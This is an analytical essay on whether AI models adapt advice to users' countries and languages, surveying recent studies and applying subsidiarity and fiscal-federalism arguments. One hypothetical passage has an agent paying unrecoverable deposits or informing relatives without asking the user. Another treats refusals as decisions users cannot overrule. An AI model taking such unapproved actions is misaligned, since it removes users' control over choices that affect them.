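The scores measure only part of what a parent would consider the substance of the advice. For example, they measure how far the advice treats homosexuality as acceptable, but not what it recommends the parent do. A reply that warned of a legal danger to the son would get the same score as one that didn't. Pourdavood argues that users in Bangladesh and Sweden receive the same underlying guidance about family obligations. The study shows only that the values behind the guidance hardly change when the user names a country.

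The study has other limits. Pourdavood deliberately picked questions on which countries disagree and gave the model only one sentence of context. A Claude model scored Claude's advice, which could hide shared blind spots, though a human coder who checked 40 replies agreed closely with the scores. The survey half of the study gave similar results on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, but both models are now old.

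The study also can't show that Anthropic's constitution caused the pattern. When Pourdavood removed the survey instructions, Claude refused 44% of the time instead of 15%, but gave nearly the same answers when it did reply, so the instructions probably didn't create the values. The values could still have come from the pretraining text or other stages of training rather than the constitution, and Pourdavood didn't compare Claude with a model trained without a constitution.

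### What changes with the language of a conversation

Language gives a model another clue about where a user lives. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, examined 309,815 real conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task. The sample covered three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 languages people most often use with Claude. For each conversation, Claude marked which of 339 values its replies expressed. The researchers then looked for values that tend to occur together and reduced them to four axes:

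- deference or caution
- warmth or rigor
- depth or brevity
- candor or execution, meaning openness about uncertainty or a polished, confident result

These axes capture only 15% of the variation in the values Claude expresses. Even after the researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values users expressed, Claude's expressed values varied by language. Claude leaned most toward warmth in Hindi and Arabic, where it often affirmed the person's ideas, and most toward rigor in English and Russian, where it corrected details and asked for evidence. It was also most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English.

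Warmth and brevity are largely matters of tone, but tone can affect what people take from an answer. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good it is. As a result, the Hindi speaker might invest money that the Russian speaker would keep.

None of this shows that Claude is responsive to local people, because Anthropic did not compare its replies with what Hindi or Russian speakers want or need. Anthropic says it did not deliberately choose the variation and does not know how much of it is desirable. Claude may be following each language's conversational norms. But Anthropic also suggests that training Claude to express consistent values may work better in languages with more data, in which case some of the variation would be a failure of training. Later training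 may teach little about local norms in any language. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) examined a set of open datasets and found cultural content in about 65% of the sampled pretraining text, 12% of the example instructions and less than 1% of the data for teaching reasoning.

Language is also a poor guide to where a user lives. A Moroccan and a Jordanian may both write in Arabic. A parent in Dhaka who writes in English would presumably get the more cautious and rigorous answers seen in English, while a relative in the same house who writes in Hindi might get more encouragement, although the family's circumstances are the same.

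Won and Hu (2026) found in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* that language can also change the action a model recommends. They took 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an English-language advice forum and translated them into twelve other languages, including Swedish but not Bengali. For each question, eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, had to recommend one of three broad approaches: confronting the problem directly, withdrawing from it, or taking a less direct route such as mediation or compromise. The models chose confrontation 34.1% of the time in English and 28.8% of the time in the other languages. Almost all of the difference went to the less direct route.

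The researchers also put the questions in English and told the models to answer as a native speaker of the other language. The models then chose confrontation 32.3% of the time, so the instruction changed their answers much less than the language itself did. One question was about a boyfriend who answers every criticism with "I didn't mean to". GPT-5.5 chose an indirect approach in Korean, but confrontation when answering in English as a Korean speaker.

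This changes the substance of the sort of advice the parents want. The effect is modest, though an average over many questions can hide larger changes in opposite directions. Won and Hu warn that their results don't show how real Korean or Swedish speakers would handle these problems. The problems stayed the same, so the models were reacting to the language and not to any new fact about the people involved. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) likewise found that ordinary requests for advice get culturally different answers in different languages.

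### Contexts that move models further

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) produced much larger changes by varying the kind of text a model was writing. They collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models. Each time, the model had to choose between two options while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task stated.

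In one experiment, models compared pairs of countries on qualities such as "vibes" and life expectancy. Changing the kind of text significantly altered their choices in 37% of comparisons. In tests on one of the models, rewording the prompt did so in 10% of comparisons and changing the temperature in 5%. Another experiment had the models choose between 50 outcomes, such as preventing a death in a particular region, receiving a sum of money or saving a hundred animals. The overall ranking was stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between kinds of text, but 61% of the outcomes moved significantly in the ranking between at least two kinds. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another also varied with the kind of text. For a typical pair, the highest rate was about two and a half times the lowest.

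Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Claude's values never change. But the experiments did not vary the user's location. Writing a school essay instead of a Reddit post can change the value a model places on a life, but it gives the model no information about the people its answer affects. The result therefore shows a large change in the substance of the answers but no evidence that they respond to place.

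Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, deliberately tried to move models' answers toward those of particular countries. They used the system prompt to tell eight models which culture to adopt, then gave them a 24-question survey based on the work of Geert Hofstede, who compared national cultures on dimensions such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. Across six countries, the instruction brought seven of the eight models closer to the real national scores. The total distance from those scores fell by 31% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 17% for GPT-5 and 13% for Claude Opus 4, but rose by 27% for Llama 3.1.

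Success also depended on the country. When Luther and Brown told the models to adopt French culture, the models' combined distance from France grew by 14%, and every one of them ended up closer to the United States. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 changed their answers between countries more than most of the other models did but were not among the most accurate, and the researchers think these two adjusted too much. An operator who gave this kind of instruction in a family-advice app might get answers that sound foreign to the developer but still not local to the family.

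### How much of the movement goes the right way

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, separated the size of a change from its direction. They put 101 questions based on the World Values Survey to four models, covering thirteen countries, and recorded three things for each question. *B* is the model's answer in English with no country named, *R* is its answer after the prompt mentions a country, and *H* is the spread of answers that people in that country gave. With *d* as a distance between 0 and 1, the two measures are:

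shift = *d*(*R*, *B*)

gain = *d*(*B*, *H*) − *d*(*R*, *H*)

The shift measures how far the answer moved, and the gain measures how much closer it came to local opinion. The gain cannot exceed the shift, and it is negative if the answer moved away. The researchers mentioned the country in several ways, such as having the user say "I am from India" or ask how someone from India would answer.

| Model | User says where they are from: shift / gain | User asks how someone there would answer: shift / gain |
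|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.166 / 0.007 | 0.261 / 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.150 / 0.018 | 0.209 / 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.168 / 0.038 | 0.238 / 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.169 / −0.007 | 0.255 / 0.034 |

When users said where they were from, all four models changed their answers noticeably, but little of the change brought them closer to local opinion. Claude moved closer by only about an eighth of the amount its answers changed, and Qwen moved slightly further away. Measuring only how much the answers changed would therefore greatly overstate how well the models adapted. When the language changed but no country was named, every model except Gemini moved further from local opinion.

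There is good reason not to expect a large gain here, because the prompt asked the model to choose the option closest to its own view. A person's opinion about God or democracy should not normally depend on where the questioner comes from, and a model that changes its stated opinion for an Indian user may just be sycophantic. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether the answers ought to change. A single answer also can't match a country's spread of opinion, so even an ideal reply would leave some distance between the two.

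The models did best where a country's values differ clearly from those of the English-speaking world. Gains were relatively large for Jordan, Egypt and India, and small or negative for Britain, Canada and the United States. Answers about religion were the easiest to predict, and answers about trust in institutions were much harder. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that the models draw on a coarse picture of each culture, which helps with large, well-known contrasts but not with finer ones. They also tried three smaller models built for Arabic, Russian and Hindi. None predicted local answers as well as GPT-5.4 or Gemini, so a model built for a region doesn't automatically represent it better.

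### Knowing about a place and using the knowledge

GPT-5.4's gain was ten times larger when the user asked for a prediction than when the user only named a country. It evidently has information about local opinion that it doesn't use in its own answers. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) tested this kind of knowledge in newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, by comparing their picture of 40 countries with several waves of the World Values Survey. The models were better at placing countries on a current map of values than at tracking how those values had changed. A parent in a fast-changing city could therefore get advice suited to attitudes from some years ago.

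Units of measurement are a simpler test than opinions of whether a model uses what it knows about a user. A French user needs Celsius and an American needs Fahrenheit, but nobody can say how far an assistant should defer to opinions. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, built nearly 5,000 conversations containing clues to the user's country, such as the name of a local shop. The user then asked about something in a picture, such as a temperature or a price. The best models identified the country about 80% of the time with one clue and almost always with two. They used the right unit much less often, even though they had been told to suit the answer to the user's background.

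The gap nearly closed for the larger models when Miao and colleagues instructed them to infer the user's background before answering, but more of it remained for smaller models. Most of the models in this study were fairly small and none was a company's best, so leading assistants may already do better. Still, the experiment shows how a model can have information about where somebody lives and what people there do, but fail to combine them. An assistant could similarly have information about the parent's location in Bangladesh and what students there can earn, but still give advice based on a Swedish student's income.

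*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) tested models on advice to children, where more is at stake than in the choice of units. The system prompt gave the child's age range and country, and another model judged the replies against rules for that country. The criteria included which trusted adults a reply recommended and where it told the child to get help. This comes closer to measuring responsiveness than a survey score does, because the right adult or helpline differs between places. Stronger models tended to adapt better, but all of them scored highest for Nigeria, and most scored lowest for Pakistan and India. Nigeria's rules may have been easier to follow, but naming the country still did not guarantee that a model would adapt equally well everywhere.

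### Survey averages and real situations

Much of this research treats a country's survey answers as the target. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this choice. For its Re³Culture dataset, more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore filled in a questionnaire about their general values, such as conformity and self-direction. They also chose realistic situations that they thought revealed their culture's values, ranked the values that should guide a response to each, and wrote the response.

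The questionnaires predicted very little about how people ranked values in specific situations. When a person ranked one value above another in a situation, their own questionnaire gave the same order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The method may explain some of this weakness, because a language model had to translate the values people named into the questionnaire's categories. But priorities also reversed between topics, which no single profile could predict. Participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction on law and social justice (0.20 against 0.15), but gave self-direction about three times as much weight as conformity on personal life choices (0.36 against 0.12).

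The daughter's plan is both a personal life choice and a family matter. If a model sided with the grandparents because it had learned from surveys that their society prizes conformity, it might misjudge what people there think about this kind of decision. Bangladesh was not in the study, so its people may weigh these things differently, but an assistant could make the same mistake about any country.

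National averages also hide disagreement. Yao and colleagues found that demographic groups within a culture differed almost as much as whole cultures did (0.306 against 0.354 on their measure). When they had language models play members of each culture, the models' answers varied less than those of the real participants. The models' answers were usually closer to what participants believed their community expected than to what participants valued themselves, and closer to the answers of younger adults than to those of people aged 45 and over. An assistant that adapts by imagining a typical member of a society may therefore give too much weight to that society's most visible norms. In the parents' case, those could be the norms the grandparents appeal to, regardless of what the parents and the daughter think.

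A model that gives identical answers in two places may still have taken local values into account. One participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The Singaporean stressed accuracy, while the Chinese participant stressed public safety and social order. The same advice can suit two places for different reasons, but a study that counts only changed answers would record this as a failure to adapt.

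If national averages are a poor guide to particular situations, as these findings suggest, Claude's failure to move toward them in Pourdavood's study is weaker evidence that its advice fits badly. The gains that Wedgwood and colleagues measured are also weaker evidence that a model has become more useful to anyone in Jordan or India.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between models. The same kind of instruction brought DeepSeek-V3.1 much closer to the target cultures and pushed Llama 3.1 further away. Asking models to predict local opinion improved Claude's answers less than its competitors', which fits Pourdavood's description of a model whose answers are hard to change. But Claude was also the most sensitive to the kind of text in Trhlik and colleagues' experiments, so a single label such as "rigid" doesn't describe it.

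The task probably explains more, since models move furthest toward a country when asked to predict its people's answers or to play one of them. Pourdavood cites an earlier study by Tao and colleagues (2024), in which GPT models came closer to the values of 71 to 81% of countries when told to answer as a person from each. Advising is different from describing or imitating people. A good doctor, for example, can predict a patient's beliefs about medicine without adopting them when prescribing. A model that predicts local answers well has some of the knowledge it would need to adapt its advice, but it may not use that knowledge.

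How much a model's answers change also depends on which values a study tests. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put survey questions to 106 models after describing situations that involved economic hardship, social norms, hierarchy or risks to the community. These descriptions easily changed how much weight the models gave to power, excitement and pleasure, but hardly affected the weight they gave to benevolence or to universalism, which covers tolerance and concern for everyone's welfare. Many of Pourdavood's questions are about tolerance and equality, so that study may have tested the values that change least. The parents' question also involves money, safety and timing, on which a model may be more flexible.

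Extended reasoning has mixed effects. Zhang and colleagues found that it made models 10 to 14% less sensitive to most of the social situations, but 13% more sensitive to those involving risk. Miao and colleagues found that it helped models choose local units, especially when they were prompted to reason about the user's background. Reasoning may have helped with units and not with values because a question about units has a right answer that reasoning can reach.

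The kind of context also matters. Pourdavood added the name of a country, Won and Hu changed the language, and Trhlik and colleagues changed the writing task, but none of them changed the circumstances of the people asking for advice. Real users often describe those themselves. In one dilemma from *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), an eldest child has a job offer abroad, but the parents are ageing, the younger siblings can't manage alone and the community considers it the eldest's duty to stay. Once a message includes details like these, the name of the country may add little. A model that ignores the word "Bangladesh" might still respond well to a parent who explains who pays the fees, where the daughter would live and what would happen if the family fell out.

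A better test would change such facts one at a time and ask local residents whether the advice had changed in the right way. It would also use newer models than Pourdavood did. The studies of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and of GPT-5.5 measure the values models express, their knowledge of countries or the effect of language, but none repeats the experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4's advice barely changed.

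## Whether a central judge that adapts can replace local decisions

Future models may adapt to places much better than the ones researchers have tested. Suppose one gave the parent in Bangladesh advice that suited her city, her income and the grandparents' standing as well as any local counsellor's would. Step 4 of the argument requires decisions that fit local conditions and that the people affected can make or correct. This model would meet the first requirement. Step 5 concludes that the model's judgment is not a local level of decision, and whether that still follows depends on how much of the case for local decisions rests on fit. For a long time, economists defended local government mostly by its results.

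### What a centre can know

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning of the economy. He granted that well-chosen experts may have the best scientific knowledge, but said that much useful knowledge is about particular circumstances, such as which cargo ship is about to sail half empty or who in a workshop has an unused skill. A central authority would have to collect these facts in the form of statistics, which lump together things that differ in ways that may matter for the decision. Hayek concluded that the planner must find some way to leave these decisions to the "man on the spot".

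An opinion article in the Khaleej Times, *Would AI enabled communism work*, inferred from Hayek's point about statistics that not even an all-powerful language model could cope with dispersed knowledge. His point doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because a parent can give the assistant particular facts instead of statistics. She can write that an aunt near the college has a spare room, and that the grandfather gives way more easily if asked in private. Hayek also allowed that a decision can use local knowledge if the person who has it actively cooperates, and a long conversation with an assistant is arguably cooperation of this kind.

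Part of Hayek's argument still holds. The parent will mention only what occurs to her, and her daughter may know things the parent doesn't. Circumstances also change after the conversation ends, and Hayek thought economic problems arise only because of change. A counsellor down the road might hear next week that the aunt has rented out the room.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case more generally. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as a café chain and the people who run its branches. If only the manager can know the neighbourhood's tastes, the business does better when she controls the branch, because she then has more reason to learn them. But AI can turn such knowledge into data that headquarters can use. Central control is then certain to do better if

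λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both branches together, and α is the share of that effort's value she could achieve without headquarters. If she could achieve half of it alone, coordination would have to make her effort more than 2.5 times as valuable.

Families gain little from such coordination. The Swedish daughter's move won't go better if it is planned together with the Bangladeshi daughter's, so λ is close to 1 and the condition fails, however much the model knows about each family. Central control could still be better when the condition fails, so this doesn't prove families should keep the decision, but it removes the main reason the theory gives for taking it away from them.

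Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig that AI can also bring central knowledge to local people. Head offices know things about marketing and supply chains that café owners don't, and an owner who can learn them from AI may no longer need a head office. A parent who can ask AI about tenancy law and student finance is likewise better able to decide without a professional. Hayek's man on the spot also needed outside information, which Hayek thought prices would supply. AI helps local decisions here through the information it provides, not through its judgment, since an assistant can explain what a room costs without favouring the daughter or the grandparents.

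### The assumption that a centre treats everyone alike

The best-known economic argument for local government is the decentralization theorem, which Wallace Oates published in 1972 and von Hagen (2002) quotes in *Fiscal Federalism and Political Decision Structures*. The theorem doesn't depend on hidden knowledge. It compares giving each place its own efficient level of a public service with giving every place the same level. If centralising saves no money and the service has no effects on other places, local levels leave people at least as well off, and usually better off. This is hard to deny, because no single level can suit both a town that wants a large library and a town that wants a small one. But the comparison matters only if a central government has to treat all places alike.

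In *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism* (2002), Oates gave two reasons why a central agency would usually provide the same level of services everywhere. It has trouble finding out what people in each locality want. Even if it knew, political pressure for equal treatment would make it hard to provide more in some areas than in others.

A model that reads context weakens both reasons. Users tell it what they want, and because conversations are private, few people notice when two families get different answers. The pressure for equal treatment could return if somebody published the answers side by side, but until then a developer can vary its service much more freely than a ministry.

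Governments were never as uniform as the theorem assumes. Breton points out in *An Introduction to Decentralization Failure* that Canada's federal government pursues different fishing policies on its Atlantic and Pacific coasts. A central government can also let its official in a district, such as a French prefect, adapt national policy to local conditions. A model that applies one developer's policy differently in each conversation resembles the prefect, but it lacks the prefect's experience of living in the district.

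Breton also found that Oates had made the assumption true by definition. In a footnote, Oates treated a central government as equivalent to a federal system if it did what local governments would have done. By that definition, a model trained by one company would count as decentralised if it gave every family the answer its own community would have chosen. Step 5 contradicts this idea, and later economists also had reason to reject it.

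Besley and Coate (2003), in *Centralized versus decentralized provision of local public goods*, replaced the assumption of uniformity with a conflict of interest. When districts share the cost of central spending, each has a reason to want more for itself at the others' expense. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024), in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, describe two versions of the theory. In one, a representative picked at random from one of two districts sets the level of a service in both. If the service has no effects across the boundary, the other district gets nothing, because spending there doesn't benefit the representative. In the other version, the representatives cooperate, but voters respond by electing people whose tastes differ from their own.

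Both versions lead to nearly the same rule as the older theory, which is to centralise only when effects across boundaries are large enough. But the reason for local decisions is now that a centre that can treat places differently may use that ability to serve whoever controls it.

This reasoning applies only in part to AI. Families don't share a budget with one another, and AI companies have no legislature. But a developer has limited time for training and testing, and commercial reasons to spend it on the markets that bring in the most money. It also wants customers in smaller markets, so it has some reason to serve them well.

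Two reforms suggest that, in practice, central governments leave much local demand unmet. According to Agrawal and colleagues, Bolivia gave localities larger grants and more control over investment, and the investments then reflected local needs better. Norway relaxed its rules on how localities divided a fixed grant between services, and spending began to follow local demand. The Norwegian case is more informative because the localities gained control without gaining money. Both central governments worked through officials and rules, so neither case shows that an AI model would do as badly.

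Von Hagen concludes from the theory that if a centre can treat regions differently, the choice between central and local decisions depends on whether citizens can take part in the centre's decisions and hold it to account. The case for local decisions is stronger when those mechanisms are weaker and when people's preferences differ more between places. AI developers serve people with very different preferences, and their users have no vote, so by this rule the case for local decisions is strong even if the model can adapt.

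### Two towns and a centre with its own view

A small example shows how much depends on the centre's own values. Suppose two towns, Ashton and Burley, disagree about how much weight advice to families should give to a young adult's independence. On a ten-point scale, Ashton wants 2 and Burley wants 8. We measure how badly an answer fits a town by squaring its distance from what the town wants, so that a large miss counts for much more than a small one.

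| Who decides | Ashton's loss | Burley's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A centre that gives both towns 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| A centre that adapts but moves halfway towards its own value of 9 | 12.25 | 0.25 | 6.25 |
| Each town, with a typical error of 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Each town, with a typical error of 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The adaptive centre knows exactly what both towns want, but it gives Ashton 5.5 and Burley 8.5. The average loss falls from 9 to 6.25, so anyone who looked only at averages would prefer it to the uniform centre. But Ashton is worse off than under the uniform centre, and the whole improvement goes to Burley, which already nearly agreed with the centre. Reporting only how well a model serves people on average could therefore hide the communities it serves worst.

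Towns also make mistakes. Local decisions beat the adaptive centre only if the towns' typical error is below 2.5, and at an error of 3 they do no better than the uniform centre. So local decision-makers don't have to be excellent, but a decision isn't good just because it is local. The towns would disagree about whether to hand over the decision. On fit alone, Ashton should keep it unless its typical error is above 3.5, while Burley should give it up unless its typical error is below 0.5.

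More generally, if the centre moves a fraction *w* of the way from a town's wish *t* to its own value *v*, the town loses *w*²(*v* − *t*)². In this example, the centre does better than towns that decide for themselves with a typical error of 2 only if *w* is below 0.4. If *w* is 0, both towns get exactly what they want, so no local decision could fit better.

If the centre also misjudged each town's wish, typically by 2 in either direction, its average loss would rise from 6.25 to 7.25. Most of that loss would still come from the centre's pull towards its own value, which better knowledge of local opinion would not reduce. GPT-5.4 already predicts local opinion much better than its own answers reflect it.

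### Good fit without authority

Now suppose that *w* is 0 and Ashton gets its 2. The cookie chain Mrs. Fields tried to run its shops roughly this way in the 1980s. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, headquarters used a system to forecast each shop's customers and send the shop instructions on when to mix dough, which cookies to push and when to hand out free samples. The instructions followed local conditions closely, but the company's co-founder Debbi Fields said, "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level."

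Seabright (1996), in *Accountability and decentralisation in government*, built an economic theory around this difference. He complained that earlier work had compared policies that varied by place with uniform ones, which he considered a separate matter from who holds power. In his theory, centralisation makes policies easier to coordinate but reduces accountability. A small town's voters can dismiss their own council but can seldom decide whether a national government survives, so a national government that treats them well this year has little to fear from them if it stops next year. Ashton's users would be in a similar position with a developer that has hundreds of millions of customers.

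An outsider can't supply some of what people value in making a decision. If the daughter and her grandparents argue for a month and agree that she may move out but will come home every weekend, each of them has accepted those terms. An assistant that proposes the same terms on the first evening may well save them the month of arguing, but they will still have to accept the terms themselves.

People who want to contest a decision need someone who must listen and can change it. *Subsidiarity, States, and Intermediate Groups* traces this idea to Johannes Althusius, who defended the rights of cities and guilds as modern states were forming. By its account, he held that a higher authority had to argue its case publicly before limiting what such a group could decide. A developer that retrains its model may change how the model treats every family quarrel without making a public case for the change,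 and perhaps without noticing it.

Von Hagen reports that some theorists also worry about who may move powers upwards. They expect central politicians to take more power than they should, and local politicians to let them, partly because it makes the local politicians less answerable to voters. They want citizens to have a veto and access to the courts. Families and schools could similarly gradually leave decisions to an assistant because it is convenient, without anyone proposing it.

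Another way to correct a decision-maker is to leave. Follesdal describes the old Ganda society, in what is now Uganda, where a tribal head dissatisfied with the chief could withdraw from his rule. This option gave the tribes some power even when they stayed. A user can leave far more easily than a tribe could, but gains less by leaving if rival models give much the same answer.

Having separate decision-makers also lets people compare them. Breton describes a theory by the economist Pierre Salmon, in which voters judge their own government's roads or schools by looking at what other governments achieve, and opposition parties can use the comparison against the government. If one decision function advises both Ashton and Burley, people in Ashton can see that Burley gets different answers, but they can't see how a different adviser would have treated Ashton. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations,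 separate groups were better at finding the superior option, which is another reason to keep some places deciding differently.

Finally, people learn by making decisions, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralisation can weaken their incentives to develop their own skills. A shop manager who only carries out a plan gets little practice at planning. A parent who consults an assistant in every family quarrel might learn from it, or might lose the habit of working things out with the family.

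These losses matter more for some decisions than for others. Hardly anyone wants a say in how a spelling checker works, for example. But even someone who cares only about results has reason to ask why a perfectly adaptive centre would keep adapting. People who can dismiss or overrule a decision-maker give it a reason to keep *w* small, so if they lose that authority, they may eventually lose the fit as well.

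### Advice, refusals and actions

The reply that an assistant only advises, and that users therefore still decide, is truer of some uses than of others.

For advice, it is largely right, because the parent makes the final decision. The assistant does influence which options she considers. She may never think of part-time study, for example, if the assistant doesn't mention it. But a friend or a newspaper column can influence her in the same way, and we don't usually say that they made her decision for her. Step 5 is therefore compatible with the decision staying local, though the local level is the parent rather than the model's judgment.

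The reply is weaker when the person acting on the advice isn't the person it affects. Suppose a college asks a model whether the daughter's reasons for deferring a year are good enough. The college is the user and can overrule the model, but the daughter can't, and she may not know that a model was involved. If staff almost always follow the model's recommendations, it has most of the power of a decision-maker, even though the college officially makes the decision.

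A refusal is a central decision in a way that advice is not, because the user can't overrule it. If the assistant won't explain how to rent a room without the grandparents' consent, the daughter can rephrase the question, but the model's judgment still determines whether she gets an answer. A defender could say that the developer is only deciding what its own product will do, like a bookshop that doesn't stock a certain book. That is fair if she can get the answer elsewhere, but the defence weakens as alternatives disappear. If every practical source refused, the result would be close to a ban.

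An agent carries out tasks instead of only answering questions, so the user may learn of a choice only after the agent has made it. If the parent tells an agent to find the daughter somewhere to live within the family's budget, the agent might reserve a hostel with a curfew, or a room in a mixed flat, and pay the deposit. The parent chose the task, but the agent used its own judgment to decide the point on which the family disagrees, without any instructions from the daughter.

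The parent can keep much of her authority by setting limits beforehand or by asking to approve the booking. But each approval takes time, and she delegated the task to save time, so she will probably check some choices and leave the rest to the agent. The reply that the user still decides is true of the choices she checks and any others she can easily undo. It isn't true if the agent, without asking her, has paid a deposit she can't recover or told the grandparents about the plan.

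### What a centre can do better

The comparison so far has favoured local decisions more than it should, because the two-town example left out several things that centres do well. The first is preventing harm to others. Oates's theorem applies only when a decision has no effects elsewhere, and many decisions have such effects. A river carries one district's pollution to the next, and a district that considers only the harm to itself will clean up too little. In the two-town example, local decisions with a typical error of 2 beat the adaptive centre by 2.25. They would lose that advantage if the towns did each other, on average, more than 2.25 of damage that the centre would have prevented.

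A centre can sometimes prevent such harm without taking over the decision. It can subsidise what helps the neighbours or charge for what hurts them. It can also set a minimum standard and let each place add to it, which von Hagen thinks may combine much of the benefit of both arrangements. But subsidies and charges work only if the centre can measure the harm, and no charge would be an adequate response to a deliberately started epidemic.

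The example also treated each town as if it were one person. Breton doubts that local populations are generally more alike than large ones, and mentions that Toronto has more than 120 ethnic groups. Suppose seven in eight of Ashton's households want their advice to be a 1 and the rest want a 9. The average wish is 2. If the town gives everyone a 2, each household in the majority loses 1 and each household in the minority loses 49. A centre that adapted to each household, but moved its advice halfway towards the centre's own preference of 9, would give the majority a 5 and the minority exactly what they want. Its average loss would be 14, twice the town's 7, but no household would lose more than 16.

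A model that answers one person at a time can therefore protect people whom a local majority would overrule. This is perhaps its greatest advantage over a town council, and it is consistent with subsidiarity if the individual is the most local unit. Follesdal objects that theories shielding local units from interference lack "quality control" over how local authorities treat individuals. A daughter whose relatives, teacher and doctor all take the grandparents' side might hear a different view only from a distant company's model. A central judge that adapted to her community would serve her worse than one that did not.

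Rights add to this argument. People who believe that nobody should be tortured don't want the rule to vary with local taste. Breton similarly thinks economists are too quick to treat uniformity as a failure of central government, when citizens may simply want some rights, such as privacy, to be the same everywhere. The political pressure for equal treatment that Oates saw as an obstacle can likewise be reasonable. If two daughters are in the same position and want the same thing, it is hard to justify helping one of them less because of the country she mentioned.

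Consistency also has a value that doesn't depend on rights. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, use the word noise for unwanted variation between judgments that ought to be the same. At an insurance company they studied, two underwriters who priced the same case typically differed by 55%, while executives had expected a difference of about 10%. Their basic equation is:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

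A town council that is sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient, with a typical error of 2, has a noise of 2 and no bias. The adaptive centre has no noise, but its bias in Ashton is 3.5. The council does better by this measure, though its citizens may disagree if similar families get different answers depending on who attends the meeting. The Dutch officials who set student grants by personal impression were noisy in this sense, and some were also prejudiced.

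A model usually repeats its verdict when it sees the same facts again, so it could remove much of this noise. But it can also add noise of its own, for example when its advice changes with the language of the question. Not all variation is noise, either. Ashton and Burley get different answers from their councils partly because they want different things, and removing that difference would make both worse off. Averaging several people's independent judgments, which the authors recommend, is one way to reduce noise without a single judge.

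Together these points make a strong case for deciding some things centrally, but a weaker one for letting a company be the centre. When a family can't handle a problem, the next level up might be a school, a professional body or a legislature. Von Hagen's version of the principle moves a task only to the next highest level of government. A developer that wants to settle the matter itself has to explain why none of the levels in between would do. Sometimes it can, because no legislature has acted or because only the developer can change what the model does.

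### Applying the test of insufficiency

Subsidiarity sorts these cases by whether the lower level is insufficient. Von Hagen stresses that a level that does a job satisfactorily, though not perfectly, should keep it. People disagree about what makes a lower level capable, so the test can't be applied mechanically. Its results differ considerably across the following four decisions.

**Help with a mass-casualty weapon.** A person asks how to make a disease spread more easily. Local decisions are clearly insufficient here, because the people at risk live everywhere and one careless community would be enough to endanger the rest, however well other families and towns decide. A developer can do better because it can make every copy of its model refuse. Goldfarb is otherwise hopeful about spreading AI's abilities widely, but accepts that doing so would also spread dangerous tools. Little is lost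 by giving up local control in this case, because hardly anybody has a legitimate interest in deciding for themselves whether to build such a weapon.

One company's refusal may not be enough, since the person could use another company's model or one that anybody can download and alter. That is a reason to involve governments as well, which moves the decision to a higher level. The test is less clear about questions near the boundary. The case for refusing to help build the weapon doesn't automatically extend to every question about the disease. A vaccine researcher, for example, may need information that looks dangerous, and her laboratory's safety committee knows much more about her than the developer does.

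Pourdavood gives the example of a parent with a gay son and disapproving grandparents. The family can decide how and when to speak to the grandparents, and the son probably knows best who can be trusted with the news. If he lives where the law punishes gay people, a standard reply that encouraged openness could put him in danger. Local judgment is sufficient for these decisions, and the assistant should follow what the parent and son tell it about their situation.

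But the family can't be the judge of whether a model should help relatives threaten the son or force him into a supposed cure, because the family may be the source of the harm. A minimum standard that applies everywhere seems justified here, as with any other protection of a person from a local majority.

The hardest question is whether the assistant should tell the parent that there is nothing wrong with being gay. People who think the son's equal standing is a universal right will say the answer shouldn't depend on where he lives, while those who think it is a moral view on which families may differ will say a company has no business settling it. Subsidiarity can't settle this disagreement because, as Follesdal argues, it gives guidance only once we have agreed on the ultimate objectives. A developer has to take a position and defend it on its merits. If its model favors the same side in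 every conversation, the developer can't claim to be leaving the matter to the family, even if that side is right.

Suppose a resident asks a model whether the town should close its smaller school and spend the money on a bus service. Most of the effects fall on the town, and voters can be capable of deciding even if they don't choose the answer an expert would. The model's developer might predict the effects of the closure better than they can, but that shows only that the developer could improve the decision, not that the voters can't make it adequately. The town can decide this well enough itself, and a model that nudged every resident towards closing small schools would be replacing a local argument with its own answer.

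The assistant can still help by explaining what the closure would save and what each side says. This takes some judgment, because it has to choose which facts to mention first, and that choice may favour one side. The test therefore supports restraint but can't guarantee neutrality. The test also allows central rules against helping someone mislead voters about the date of the vote or keep a minority from the polls, since a local majority may be unwilling to stop that.

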